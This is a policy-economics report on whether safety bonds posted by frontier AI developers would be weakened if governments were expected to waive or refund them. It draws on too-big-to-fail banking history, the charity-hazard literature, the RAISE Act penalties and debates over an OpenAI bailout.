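# Would a safety bond be collected from an AI developer the government cannot afford to lose?

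## What a safety bond is and how an expected rescue can weaken it

A safety bond is money or property that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer stands to lose if it breaks a stated safety commitment. Similar arrangements have long been common. A tenant leaves a deposit with a landlord and gets it back if the flat is in good order. A building contractor buys a bond that pays the client if the work stops halfway. In each case, whoever makes the promise stands to lose something valuable, as well as their reputation, if they break it.

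Requiring safety bonds from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, is appealing because they have made many safety promises and face small penalties for breaking them. But governments may come to depend on a few of these companies for defence work or economic growth. People may then expect the government to leave such a company's bond uncollected, or to quietly repay what it lost, much as investors expected rescues of the largest banks. The question here is how much that expectation would weaken the bond.

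A safety bond puts the developer's own money at risk. Some proposals for AI instead use "bond" to mean a tradable loan, in which outside investors put up money and lose it to victims if an AI system does harm. Such a bond affects the developer mainly through the interest it has to offer those investors.

### One bond, from posting to forfeiture

Suppose a developer promises not to release its next model until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons. The developer deposits $50 million in a bank account for two years. The agreement defines breach narrowly, as selling access to the model before the laboratory has signed its report. If someone alleges a breach, three arbitrators hear both sides and decide. If they find one, the bank pays the $50 million to a fund for victims of AI accidents. Taking the money after a proven breach is called forfeiture.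 If nobody proves a breach, the developer gets its money back with interest after the two years.

Each of those choices affects how easily the developer can avoid paying. A vague definition of breach ("fails to take reasonable care") makes it easier for lawyers to dispute whether a breach occurred. It is easier for a minister to pressure an official who owes the job to the ministry than to pressure an arbitrator. If the money goes to the state, the state can forgive the debt on its own, whereas an accident fund with a legal right to the $50 million has a reason to object.

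In this example, the developer would lose its deposit for releasing the model early, even if the model proved harmless. Under ordinary liability, a court awards damages after somebody has suffered harm. That may be no use for the worst harms. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes an "extreme judgment-proof problem", in which a catastrophe is so large that hardly anyone is left who could answer for it afterwards. A bond on conduct at least gives someone the chance to collect before the catastrophe.

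### Deposit, surety and suspended penalty

The $50 million above is a cash deposit. This is the hardest form of bond for a developer to avoid paying, because it has already handed over the money. It is also expensive: if the developer could earn 10 percent a year on that money in its own business and the account pays 4 percent, the deposit costs it $3 million a year even when nothing goes wrong.

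A developer can pay less up front by using a surety, an insurer or bank that charges a fee and promises to pay the bond if the developer does not. Sureties normally keep the right to recover the money from the developer, so the developer should still bear the loss in the end. The surety also has its own money at risk, which gives it a reason to check how the developer behaves. That reason is weaker if the surety, too, expects the government to step in.

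A suspended penalty is barely a bond, because nobody puts up anything in advance. The developer and a regulator agree on a sum that the developer owes only if it commits a breach. Collecting that sum takes a fresh effort against a company that still has the money and can spend some of it on lawyers. A government that wants to be lenient can do nothing. If the developer has made a deposit and the bank must pay out when the arbitrators find a breach, the government has to act deliberately to be lenient, and other people can notice and challenge that act.

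### What developers stand to lose today

No frontier developer appears to have posted a safety bond as of December 2026, and no law appears to require one. The existing measures are a voluntary accord and some fairly small fines.

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on self-policing AI development at the White House on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the one-page text states no consequences for a company that ignores it and sets up no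 enforcement mechanism. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that security laws would punish companies that neglect the problem. Safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after the damage is done, a gap that a bond on conduct could fill.

The fines come from the states. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its penalty clause, *§ 1427. Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026), lets the attorney general sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the developer's own "frontier AI framework", which describes its safety practices. This last ground is close to a safety bond, because the company can lose money for breaking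 its own promise. But the company posts no money in advance, the attorney general doesn't have to sue, and the act gives private parties no right to sue in the attorney general's place.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut both maximum fines by nine-tenths. Before the change, a first violation could have cost a developer $10 million and each later one $30 million. The New York State Senate's text of the amending bill defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The largest possible first fine is therefore less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law covers. Under the old maximum, it would have been about 2 percent for a company just over the threshold.

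Illinois chose the same two amounts and starting date in a law the governor signed on July 6, 2026 (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The law also requires annual independent audits from 2028. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's 2025 law, S.B. 53, caps financial penalties at $1 million and, unlike the bill Governor Newsom vetoed a year earlier, does not focus on making companies liable for harm their systems cause.

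Penalties this small hardly raise the question of rescue, because no government needs to save a company with half a billion dollars of revenue from a $1 million fine. So even if officials collected every penalty under these laws, we would learn little about whether they would collect a stake large enough to change a decision about releasing a model. The experience with large stakes comes from banking.

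### How "too big to fail" arose

"Too big to fail" is the belief that a government will not let a firm collapse because others would suffer too much. In May 1984 Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank among the ten largest in the United States, faced a run by depositors whose balances far exceeded the federal insurance limit. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation promised to protect all the bank's depositors and general creditors, insured or not. That September the comptroller of the currency, who supervises national banks, indicated to Congress that regulators would not let the eleven largest banks fail. Representative Stewart McKinney replied that the country now had a new kind of bank, one "too big to fail", and the phrase came into common use.

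The Continental rescue fully protected depositors and creditors, but shareholders lost nearly everything and the top managers lost their jobs. People who use Continental as shorthand for a bailout tend to leave out those losses, which matter a good deal for safety bonds.

The rescues of 2008 were far larger. In March the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, helped finance JPMorgan Chase's purchase of the investment bank Bear Stearns. In September the government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and a day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. In October Congress authorised a $700 billion programme, which the Treasury used in part to put public capital into banks. Lehman's creditors had some reason to expect help after Bear Stearns and got none, but the panic that followed probably made it harder to believe that a government would refuse again.

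By then investors saw the largest banks as having an implicit guarantee, which is a public rescue that no law promises but that investors expect and price in. A lender who expects a rescue will accept a lower interest rate, and economists have tried to estimate from such rates what the guarantee was worth.

Special rules for "systemically important" banks followed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put the largest American banks under stricter supervision and required them to plan for their own orderly failure. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, published its first list of banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and banks on the list have to hold extra capital. Governments also developed resolution, a legal procedure that keeps a failing firm's vital services running while its owners and creditors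 bear losses. They paired it with bail-in, which covers the losses by writing down or converting investors' claims instead of using public money. Governments hoped that having a tolerable way to let a bank fail would make people believe them when they refused to rescue one.

### Charity hazard

Economists who study disaster insurance have a name for what an expected rescue does to behaviour. Charity hazard is taking less care because one expects public relief after a disaster. The homeowner on a flood plain who skips flood insurance, on the theory that the government always sends help, is the usual example. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, carries the term over to companies, where the prospect of a government bailout or subsidy "caps downside risk". (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so the article's interest in insurance is not purely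 academic.)

Trout measures the effect against an idealised world in which firms are uninsured and fully informed and the courts work properly. There, a firm adds precautions until the cost of the next one equals its benefit to society. If taxpayers cover part of any loss, the firm still pays the full price of each precaution but gets only part of the saving, so it stops adding them sooner.

Private insurance can also make customers less careful, a problem known as moral hazard, but insurers have ways to limit it. Trout lists several, including deductibles, premiums that reflect the individual customer's risk, monitoring, and refusal to pay when the customer was grossly negligent. An implicit guarantee normally has none of these, which is a reason to expect it to cause more carelessness than an ordinary policy of the same size.

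The economist James Buchanan set out the underlying logic in a 1975 essay, "The Samaritan's Dilemma". He imagined a donor who can help or not help, and a recipient who can work or not work. The donor would most like to help someone who works, but would rather help an idle recipient than refuse help. A recipient who sees this, and who prefers not to work, takes the help and stays idle. The donor could threaten to withhold help, but the recipient knows that carrying out the threat would hurt the donor too. Buchanan thought the donor could solve this by settling on a rule in advance instead of deciding case by case.

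A safety bond suffers from time inconsistency, because the threat to collect it is wise to make in advance but can be harmful to carry out. Before any breach, the government wants the developer to believe that it will collect. After a breach, collecting might immediately delay a military project or frighten investors, while the benefit of strictness, better conduct by other firms, would be years away. Trout's 2024 paper states that governments "cannot credibly commit" to leaving a critical sector without a bailout, and so they act as its implicit insurer. The argument rests on governments' position and cites the banking literature, but the paper offers no evidence about AI companies in particular. "Cannot" also seems a bit strong, since the US government let Lehman Brothers fail in 2008.

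A government that rescued an AI developer would be acting mostly out of self-interest, so "charity" is a slightly misleading word for it. Its decision would depend less on how badly off the developer was than on how much the government would miss the developer's services and whether it could buy them elsewhere. A rich developer could therefore be more likely to be rescued than a struggling one.

### Waiver, refund by rescue and lack of money

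Suppose that releasing the model a month early, ahead of a rival, is worth $20 million to the developer. If the developer is certain to forfeit the $50 million deposit, breaking its promise would leave it $30 million worse off, so it waits for the laboratory.

A rescue can weaken the bond before any money is collected, by means of a waiver. A waiver is a decision not to collect a bond or penalty that is due, or to accept something milder instead. Suppose the arbitrators find a breach, but the defence ministry wants the model on its networks by spring. Officials persuade the accident fund to settle for a promise of more testing. The developer pays for some extra tests and keeps nearly all of its $20 million.

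The rescue can also come after the bond is collected. The bank pays out the full $50 million, and three months later the developer wins a government contract on terms worth $40 million more than it would otherwise have got. This is a refund by rescue, meaning public aid that gives back to the firm, openly or not, some of what it forfeited. The developer's real loss is $10 million, so it still comes out $10 million ahead by releasing early. A refund is much harder to spot than a waiver, since there may be good reasons for the contract and nobody has to mention the bond. A law that forbade waivers would not prevent it. Different bodies may also make the two decisions, because a regulator or court collects penalties while a ministry or legislature grants contracts, loans and tax relief.

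A firm that is simply too poor to pay presents a different problem from either of these. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and Trout lists judgment-proofness next to charity hazard because both limit what the firm can lose. A judgment-proof firm can lose only what it owns. A developer with $10 million in the bank has little to fear from a $50 million suspended penalty, regardless of how much the government values it. The remedy is to take the money in advance or require a surety. A full deposit solves the problem up to the amount of the bond, but it does not prevent a waiver or refund.

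The same company can also have both problems. A developer might have borrowed heavily to build data centres and also run systems the army uses every day. Collecting a large bond from it could push it towards insolvency, which would give the government a reason for rescue that would not exist with a richer firm.

### The claim in three links

This report tests a claim with three parts: the government would rescue the developer by waiving or refunding the bond, the developer knows this, and the bond therefore deters less than its face value suggests. All three must be true, and each could be false for reasons unrelated to the others.

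The support for the first claim so far is the analogy with banks and Trout's argument about commitment. The analogy is imperfect, because governments stepped in when banks were about to collapse, and taking a bond need not bring a company anywhere near collapse. A developer with billions in revenue that lost $50 million would face angry shareholders and bad press, but its services would keep running. Officials have a reason to waive the forfeiture only if it endangers something they need, or if the company can persuade them that it does. That argument becomes more believable as the bond gets bigger, but a small bond may not deter. Whether AI companies are in the banks' position at all is a separate question, for which Trout offers some conditions.

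The second link depends on what developers believe the government will do, which may differ from what it actually does. A firm that counts on a rescue can be just as careless whether or not the rescue ever comes. An unexpected rescue cannot have made the rescued firm careless beforehand, though it will affect what the next firm expects. So a government that has privately decided to collect the bond gains nothing from that decision until developers believe it will collect.

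The third link depends on how large and likely the expected relief is, and on who receives it. When Continental Illinois was rescued, its creditors were protected, but its owners and managers lost heavily. If a rescue of an AI developer went the same way, the people who decide when to release a model would still have plenty to lose, and the bond would keep much of its effect. A quiet waiver that left the same shareholders and executives in place would weaken the bond far more.

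## Judging whether the government would rescue a given AI developer

Most public debate about rescuing AI companies concerns companies that run out of money. But a developer can forfeit a safety bond while its business is thriving, and a government that would never bail it out might still waive the penalty. So before asking whether officials would rescue a particular firm, we need to specify whether they would be rescuing it from insolvency or from losing its bond.

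### Financing failure, safety disaster and painful penalty

In a financing failure, the developer cannot pay its suppliers or lenders. The government can keep it going only by funding it through a loan, a guarantee or a purchase of shares, and usually has to do so in public.

In a safety disaster, a model helps cause deaths or wrecks something people rely on, such as a power grid. Victims need help at once, whoever is to blame, so the state may pay for some help that the developer should have paid for.

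A penalty can hurt a developer without either of these happening, as in the example of the $50 million deposit. The sums officials would waive or refund are small compared with a bailout, and few people outside the industry would notice the waiver or refund.

One event can also cause another. An accident may reveal a broken safety commitment and so lead to forfeiture of the bond. Investors may pull out after arbitrators find that a developer broke such a commitment, and officials who expected only to collect a penalty would then have to deal with a financing failure.

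Trout gives two conditions for charity hazard among frontier developers. First, a catastrophe from advanced AI would have to be large enough to trigger an emergency response from the government. Second, people would have to see the industry as so critical to the economy or national security that the government would be willing, or forced, to prop it up afterward. Trout considers the first condition met for as long as experts cannot rule out the worst dangers, such as a criminal using a model to make biological weapons or AI agents bringing down critical infrastructure. Trout thinks the second is becoming more likely to be met, because administrations of both parties have increasingly treated the industry as critical.

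These conditions only partly apply to a safety bond. They concern the whole industry, whereas a bond belongs to one company, and a government can be determined to have an American AI industry without caring much which companies are in it. Officials can also waive a forfeiture when there has been no catastrophe, and because a waiver is a much smaller step than a bailout, a weaker reason may be enough.

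Four tests help judge whether the government would rescue a particular developer: whether rivals could replace it, whether the state depends on it, whether its failure would spread through the financial system, and whether an accident would bring it support or a backlash. These tests can give conflicting answers. For example, an army might find a developer irreplaceable while the central bank has no interest in saving it.

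### Could rivals replace the firm?

The main argument against rescue dates from November 2025, when a remark by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, caused a public row. In an interview on November 5, Friar suggested that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance data-centre chips. Asked whether this meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." The exchange appears in a January 2026 letter from Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

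Friar soon called the remark clumsily worded. Altman wrote on November 6 that OpenAI does "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that many people had taken Friar to want the kind of support that governments gave the financial system. Friar had described something narrower, a guarantee given in advance to make lenders more willing to pay for construction. The public would have to cover the losses if the loans went bad, but that is different from saving a company that has already failed.

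David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, answered that there would be no federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, agrees, and sees no parallel between technology companies and banks. On this view a technology company is mostly a group of talented people, and its failure usefully scatters them to other firms. The example is OpenAI itself. When its board fired Altman in 2023, almost every employee threatened to leave for Microsoft. (The board soon took Altman back, so nobody found out how well the work would have survived the move.)

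Competition since then mostly supports Sacks. In late 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all selling models of broadly similar strength, and an ordinary business that lost access to one could move most of its work to another. Leicht also points out in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, written a few weeks after the Friar episode, that another company could take over a failed developer's data centres, whereas a car factory is expensive to convert to any other use.

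Leicht still finds a weakness in Sacks's argument. The country may not need OpenAI directly, but OpenAI has so many deals with other companies, and so many people treat it as a stand-in for AI in general, that it is hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive its failure. Having five companies offers less protection if the same shock hits all of them.

That objection has much less force against a penalty, because taking a deposit from one developer doesn't harm its rivals and may send them some customers. Sacks was talking about bailouts, but the argument from competition is a better reason to expect a government to collect a bond than to expect it to let a large developer collapse.

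The harder problem is how long replacing the developer would take. "Others will take its place" may be true over two years but not over two months. Suppose a ministry has built a planning system around one developer's model. To switch, it has to test the new model, approve it for secret networks and rewrite the software that connects to it, and the new supplier needs enough spare computing power to take on the work. Until that is done, the ministry effectively has one supplier, however many companies sell a similar model to the public.

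Competition also helps less if several developers break the same commitment. When one developer skips a safety test and gains a month, the others have a reason to skip it too. A government can perhaps manage without one developer for a while, but it will be much less willing to enforce a rule against all of them at once, particularly if enforcement includes a ban on using their models.

Anyone applying this test should therefore start from a particular service and ask who else could supply it, how soon, and whether that supplier has also broken its promises, since counting frontier companies doesn't reveal any of this.

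### Does the state depend on it?

Leicht argues that governments rescue large firms for their political relevance, which usually comes from jobs or strategic value. Stock-market value is a poor guide to which firms get rescued. The American carmakers rescued in 2008 and 2009 employed many people in Michigan, a state that matters in elections. Lockheed got government help in 1971 because the country needed it to build weapons. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, most of them in California, where a presidential candidate has little to gain. Any case for rescuing it would more likely rest on strategic value, as Lockheed's did.

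People who otherwise disagree lend support to the strategic argument. The technology journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes as an opposing voice, thinks a public backstop "is not as insane as it sounds". He reasons that if politicians believe the race with China is existential, public money for the companies running it follows. Warren wrote to Altman to head off a bailout, yet her letter describes continued leadership in AI as critical to the country's economy and security.

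A government whose policy depends on having an AI industry may not depend on any particular developer. It depends on a developer if some public service or military system would stop, or get noticeably worse, without what that developer supplies. An agency that uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch suppliers quickly, but one whose analysts rely all day on a model adapted to secret data may not be able to. The time needed to replace the developer's most important government contract is therefore a much better measure of dependence than the number of contracts it holds.

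Forfeiting a bond by itself leaves the developer's computers running. The government's dependence on the developer therefore affects whether the bond is collected mainly when the firm is short of cash, or when it can plausibly threaten to delay a government project while it deals with the loss.

Leicht gives another reason to doubt a bailout. The strategic case for saving an AI company rests on what AI will be able to do in the future, and people will question that case if the company has just failed because customers did not pay enough for its products. This doubt may not arise for a developer that forfeits a bond for releasing a model early. It may have broken its promise because the model was valuable, and the defence ministry may want the model for the same reason. The government would then have to decide whether to collect the bond when the strategic case for protecting the developer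 was strongest.

A government that already supports the industry has more ways to reduce a developer's losses. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for tax credits, loans and other help for companies building AI infrastructure, according to Warren. In October it asked officials to extend a 35 percent tax credit, created to bring chip factories back to the United States, to AI servers and data centres. It also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, including makers of electrical equipment for data centres. Altman disavowed guarantees for OpenAI, but Warren notes that his statement left room for support to the whole industry, which would greatly benefit OpenAI.

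Warren treats these requests as groundwork for a bailout. Leicht thinks critics unfairly read a bailout into sensible proposals for the supply chain. For a bond, much depends on whether the developer gets the money because it forfeited the bond. Suppose a developer will receive a $100 million tax credit whether or not it keeps its promise. The credit makes it richer, but breaking the promise still costs it the full $50 million. If officials enlarge the credit after the forfeiture, or rush through a contract to help the company recover, it has received a refund. General support for the industry does not weaken a bond by itself, but it gives officials a convenient way to weaken one.

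A developer can also gain from merely seeming indispensable. Leicht doubts that a bailout was ever OpenAI's main aim. The impression that the government will support OpenAI helps it win partners and investors who worry about a bubble, and makes politicians nervous about withdrawing favourable policies. Friar's remark damaged that impression by forcing the White House to deny it. Anyone assessing a safety bond should therefore give little weight to a company's own account of how much the country needs it.

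### Would its fall spread through finance?

Banks owed one another so much that the failure of one could bring down the next. AI developers have started to form similar connections, through suppliers, landlords and investors as much as through lenders.

Warren's letter details the case against OpenAI. The company had committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its annualised revenue in 2025 was $20 billion. The commitments included $250 billion for computing services from Microsoft, which owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, and $300 billion for services from Oracle. Nvidia had promised to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use much of the money to buy computing power from Nvidia. Other companies had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for OpenAI, and would still owe that money if OpenAI stopped paying them.

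Warren calculated a gap of up to $300 billion between the commitments and the revenue to pay for them. The calculation assumes OpenAI meets its own forecasts of $100 billion of revenue in 2028 and then $200 billion a year through 2033. It leaves out the roughly $90 billion of revenue OpenAI expected in 2026 and 2027, which would narrow the gap. But it also leaves out costs beyond the commitments, such as most salaries, so the figure could be too high or too low. OpenAI could also cancel or postpone some of the spending. Leicht notes that much of the money in the AI boom is still only promised, for unbuilt data centres and unshipped chips.

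Federal Reserve officials grew more openly worried during 2026. In early August, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, said that AI had perhaps grown large enough for policymakers to discuss it at the level of the whole economy. He asked whether it was becoming another sector that was too big to fail, according to *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'* (Stanciuc, 2026). He was asking about the sector and did not forecast a rescue of any company.

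By November the concern was wider. Some 87 percent of the contacts surveyed for the Fed's Financial Stability Report named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). That figure includes people worried about cyberattacks or falling share prices as well as complicated borrowing, so it is less alarming than it looks. In a speech on November 16, Fed governor Michael Barr said AI companies' obligations outside their balance sheets exceeded $3 trillion and had grown faster than their recorded debt. He said the arrangements could make it harder for investors to tell who would bear a loss, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Six days earlier, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had warned that such financing made it harder to judge the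 risk that the other party to a deal would fail to pay, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, dismissed the idea of "systemic" risk from the AI boom on October 21, as technology shares fell around the world, according to Ruberry (2026), in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*. He was speaking at a closed investor conference in New York. Part of his reasoning was that some of the smartest people in the world had nearly all their wealth in these companies and believed in what they were building, according to Long Yue, in *贝森特闭门会向华尔街放话*, a Chinese account based on the Financial Times. A week later he told CNBC that AI financing was not a problem at all, because the specialist cloud companies investors were worried about were only a small part of the industry,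 according to Dong Jing (2026), in *贝森特“安抚华尔街”*.

The point about specialist cloud companies is directly relevant to the test, because a small firm's failure is easier to absorb. The point about wealthy founders is much weaker, since founders can be right about a technology while the people who lent money to build it lose heavily. Brian Judge (2026) gives two examples in *金融稳定应成为美联储AI议程核心*, a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai: the railway boom that ended in the panic of 1873 and the telecoms and internet boom of the 1990s. A Treasury secretary also has good reason to sound calm during a sell-off, whatever the Treasury thinks privately. Bessent was arguing that nobody would need a bailout, and neither account reports him promising to refuse one.

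Judge, who directs research for a finance and democracy programme at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a scenario in which lenders become unsure whether data centres will earn enough to repay their debts and stop renewing short-term loans. Borrowers would then have to sell assets into a falling market, and the lower prices would frighten more lenders. The Fed would face great pressure to guarantee data-centre debt and the non-bank lenders that hold it, much as it supported money market funds in 2020.

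Judge and Leicht disagree about how well the assets would keep their value, which affects how bad a developer's failure would be. Leicht expects other companies to find good uses for a failed developer's data centres and staff, although at lower prices. Judge points out that chips make up about half the cost of an AI data centre and are hard to use after three to five years, so the collateral may lose value faster than borrowers repay the loans. Both could be right, because a rival might buy the chips cheaply while the lender who financed them at full price takes a large loss. The public would then keep its AI services, but the financial system might still need help.

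If that help came, it would go mainly to lenders. A Fed guarantee for data-centre debt might keep a developer's suppliers in business without giving the developer's shareholders anything. That would be a rescue of the AI boom, but it would not refund the developer's bond.

The size of the forfeiture also matters. A company with $20 billion of annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so a $50 million forfeiture would cost it less than a day's sales, too little to worry a central banker. A $5 billion forfeiture would take a quarter of the year's revenue from a company that is already losing money. Even that loss is small next to commitments of more than a trillion dollars, and the greater danger would come from investors' reaction to a public finding of breach halfway through a funding round. Warren quotes a Wall Street Journal judgement that OpenAI's strategy "requires near-constant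 fundraising".

### Would an accident bring support or a backlash?

Officials may want to punish a company after something goes wrong, but the case for expecting a rescue assumes they will want to help it. Trout argues that the more likely an AI disaster is to bring a regulatory backlash, the less reason there is to expect charity hazard.

Trout's main example is nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011, each country's nuclear industry faced public anger, stricter regulators, reduced profits and slower expansion. Japan had relied on its reactors for electricity but still shut down nearly all of them for several years, so economic importance did not protect the companies. The accidents also helped movements against nuclear power in other countries, including Germany and Switzerland.

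The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 is a useful comparison because some companies were clearly at fault. On what Trout calls a cursory look, the government's charity towards them was quite limited. They relied on its emergency services and funds, even if they eventually paid the government back. Trout suggests that help to an AI developer might likewise be emergency containment, relief for victims, or favourable loans and contracts to speed the industry's recovery. A government can pay victims first and bill the developer later, so relief for victims helps the developer only if the government doesn't send the bill.

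AI companies could not count on much public sympathy. Leicht expects their unpopularity to make a bailout dangerous for any White House that delivered one, with critics already active in both parties. Judge thinks AI is less popular than Wall Street was in 2007. Some politicians see an opportunity in this. Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote in November that Congress "must make it clear" that no AI company is too big to fail. In September 2026, according to a headline listed beside Long's article, Bessent blamed a hacking incident at OpenAI on its management, which is a small sign of how an administration friendly to the industry responds when a company makes a mistake.

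Trout's qualification, "to an extent", seems about right, because a backlash and a rescue can still both happen. Different officials control them, so a legislature can pass a harsh new law for the whole industry while a defence ministry protects the one supplier it needs this year. The government may also want the developer's engineers on hand in the first weeks to contain the damage, and anger may lead to fines or prosecutions only after an inquiry.

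Public anger can discourage a government from waiving the forfeiture of a safety bond, but it is strongest after people have been hurt. A minister would take an enormous political risk by waiving the forfeiture after a fatal accident if an investigation found that the developer had skipped a promised test, but hardly anyone would care whether the developer paid if it skipped the same test and nothing happened. The government could therefore most easily grant a quiet waiver for breaches that have harmed nobody, which a bond on conduct is meant to punish.

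Rivals might care about an AI developer's breach when the public doesn't. A careless company can ruin the reputation of its whole industry, and American nuclear operators concluded after Three Mile Island that they were "hostages of each other". Their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing damning information to the federal regulator. But companies that share a reputation can also have reason to keep quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to emerge, other plant owners pressed the two sides to settle. AI developers might similarly want a competitor's breach out of the news, even if it then went unpunished.

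### A start-up and a large company compared

Suppose two developers each deposit $1 billion and promise not to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it. Both release early, and nobody is hurt. Arbitrators find that both broke their promise, and officials have to decide whether to demand the full deposit from each.

The start-up has $20 billion of annual revenue but loses money, and it needs to raise more money from investors this year. It has promised to spend $300 billion on computing over the next several years. An army logistics system uses one of its models. Two competitors could supply a replacement, but the army thinks switching would take nine months.

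The army cannot yet replace this company, although commercial customers could switch to its rivals. The forfeiture equals 5 percent of the company's revenue, which it could bear if the funding round went ahead but perhaps not if investors withdrew. Its managers can argue to the defence ministry, at least partly truthfully, that collecting everything now might interrupt a system soldiers are using. There has been no accident to anger the public. The government seems quite likely to show some leniency, probably by accepting instalments or renewing a contract early, since either would be easier to defend than returning the whole deposit.

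An outright bailout is less likely, even though the start-up is fragile. If it ran out of money, the army could pay to keep the logistics system running for nine months while competitors hired the staff and bought the computers. The owners could lose everything without the service stopping. If the failure threatened many lenders at once, the Fed might step in to protect them, but the start-up's shareholders would have little claim to that help. The start-up would be in an even worse position after a deadly accident, because politicians could punish it and turn to its rivals.

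Whether the government would rescue a developer depends as much on the date as on the company. Once the army has a tested replacement, the government loses its strongest reason for leniency. The same breach could go unpunished in March but cost the company its full deposit the following January if the army has tested a replacement by then.

The second laboratory belongs to a company that earns $100 billion a year in profit from advertising, software and cloud services. Government departments use its models and keep much of their email and data on its computers. They would need months to replace the models and years to move the email and data.

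This company is far closer than the start-up to being too big to fail. If the parent company faced collapse, a government would almost certainly step in to keep the email and data services going, whatever it had said about bailouts. But a $1 billion forfeiture is less than four days' profit. It would not interrupt any services or give lenders reason to worry, and the parent could cover the laboratory's losses without help. Officials therefore could not plausibly claim that they were waiving the money to save a service.

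The company still has bargaining power. It could hint at delays to a government project, or ask for better terms on its next cloud contract, which could effectively refund the bond and would be hard to spot among so many contracts. But carrying out a threat would lose it business and give its competitors an opening, so officials should not be too frightened of one. Leniency here would more likely result from lobbying than from the government's need for the company, and collecting the bond would do the government comparatively little harm.

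The $1 billion deposit may be too small to change this company's behaviour. A $20 billion deposit might be large enough, but the company would still have four-fifths of a year's profit and could keep every service running after forfeiting it. Losing $20 billion would cost the start-up a full year's revenue and probably put it out of business, and officials would have to decide, before the army's nine months were up, whether to collect.

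## Measuring how much rescue investors already expect

A developer's managers are unlikely to tell anyone how much they count on a rescue, but its lenders partly reveal their own expectations through the interest they charge. For decades, economists have used such prices to estimate how much rescue investors expect. Nearly all of this work concerns banks, which have many lenders, long records and bonds that trade every day.

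The extra interest a borrower pays above a safe rate, such as the US Treasury's, is its credit spread. Traders count it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2014) breaks down the spread on a bank's debt like this:

spread = q × (p × S + (1 − p) × L)

Here q is the chance that the bank gets into distress within a year, and p is the chance that the government then bails it out. Lenders lose a share S of their money in a bailout and a share L without one. Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of distress, and its lenders would lose 60 percent of their money without a bailout and nothing with one. If lenders expect no bailout, the spread is 120 basis points. If they think a bailout has a 50 percent chance, the spread is 60 basis points.

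But they would also accept 60 from a bank that nobody would rescue and that had only a 1 percent chance of distress. A low interest rate can therefore mean that investors expect a rescue or just that the bank is safe. Economists have four main ways of telling the two apart.

### Comparing large banks with small ones

The most direct way to measure how much rescue investors expect is to compare what large and small banks pay to borrow. The researcher takes the yields on their bonds, subtracts a safe rate for the same maturity, adjusts for each bank's risk, and checks whether the large banks still pay less.

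Adjusting for differences between banks can reverse the result. The IMF found that the most important American banks paid less to borrow than banks with similar debt relative to capital. Without that adjustment, they paid more than other banks for most of 2003 to 2013, which people often cite as evidence that there is no subsidy. But they also had more debt relative to capital than other banks, and their bonds ran for longer.

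The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, built 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013 for its report *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014). The models differed in how they measured a bank's size, its risk and how easily its bonds traded. Each one estimated what a banking group with $1 trillion in assets would pay to borrow, compared with an equally risky group with $10 billion.

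For 2008 and 2009, the larger group borrowed more cheaply in all 42 models, and nearly all of those differences were statistically significant. For 2013, the larger group paid more in 30 of the 42 models, significantly so in 18, but paid significantly less in eight. Choosing a different reasonable model could therefore reverse the 2013 result.

GAO also found that the large groups might again have borrowed more cheaply from 2010 to 2013 if banks had been as risky as they were during the crisis. A guarantee is worth very little to lenders who see hardly any chance of distress, so a small gap in borrowing costs in a calm year is weak evidence that investors have stopped expecting rescues.

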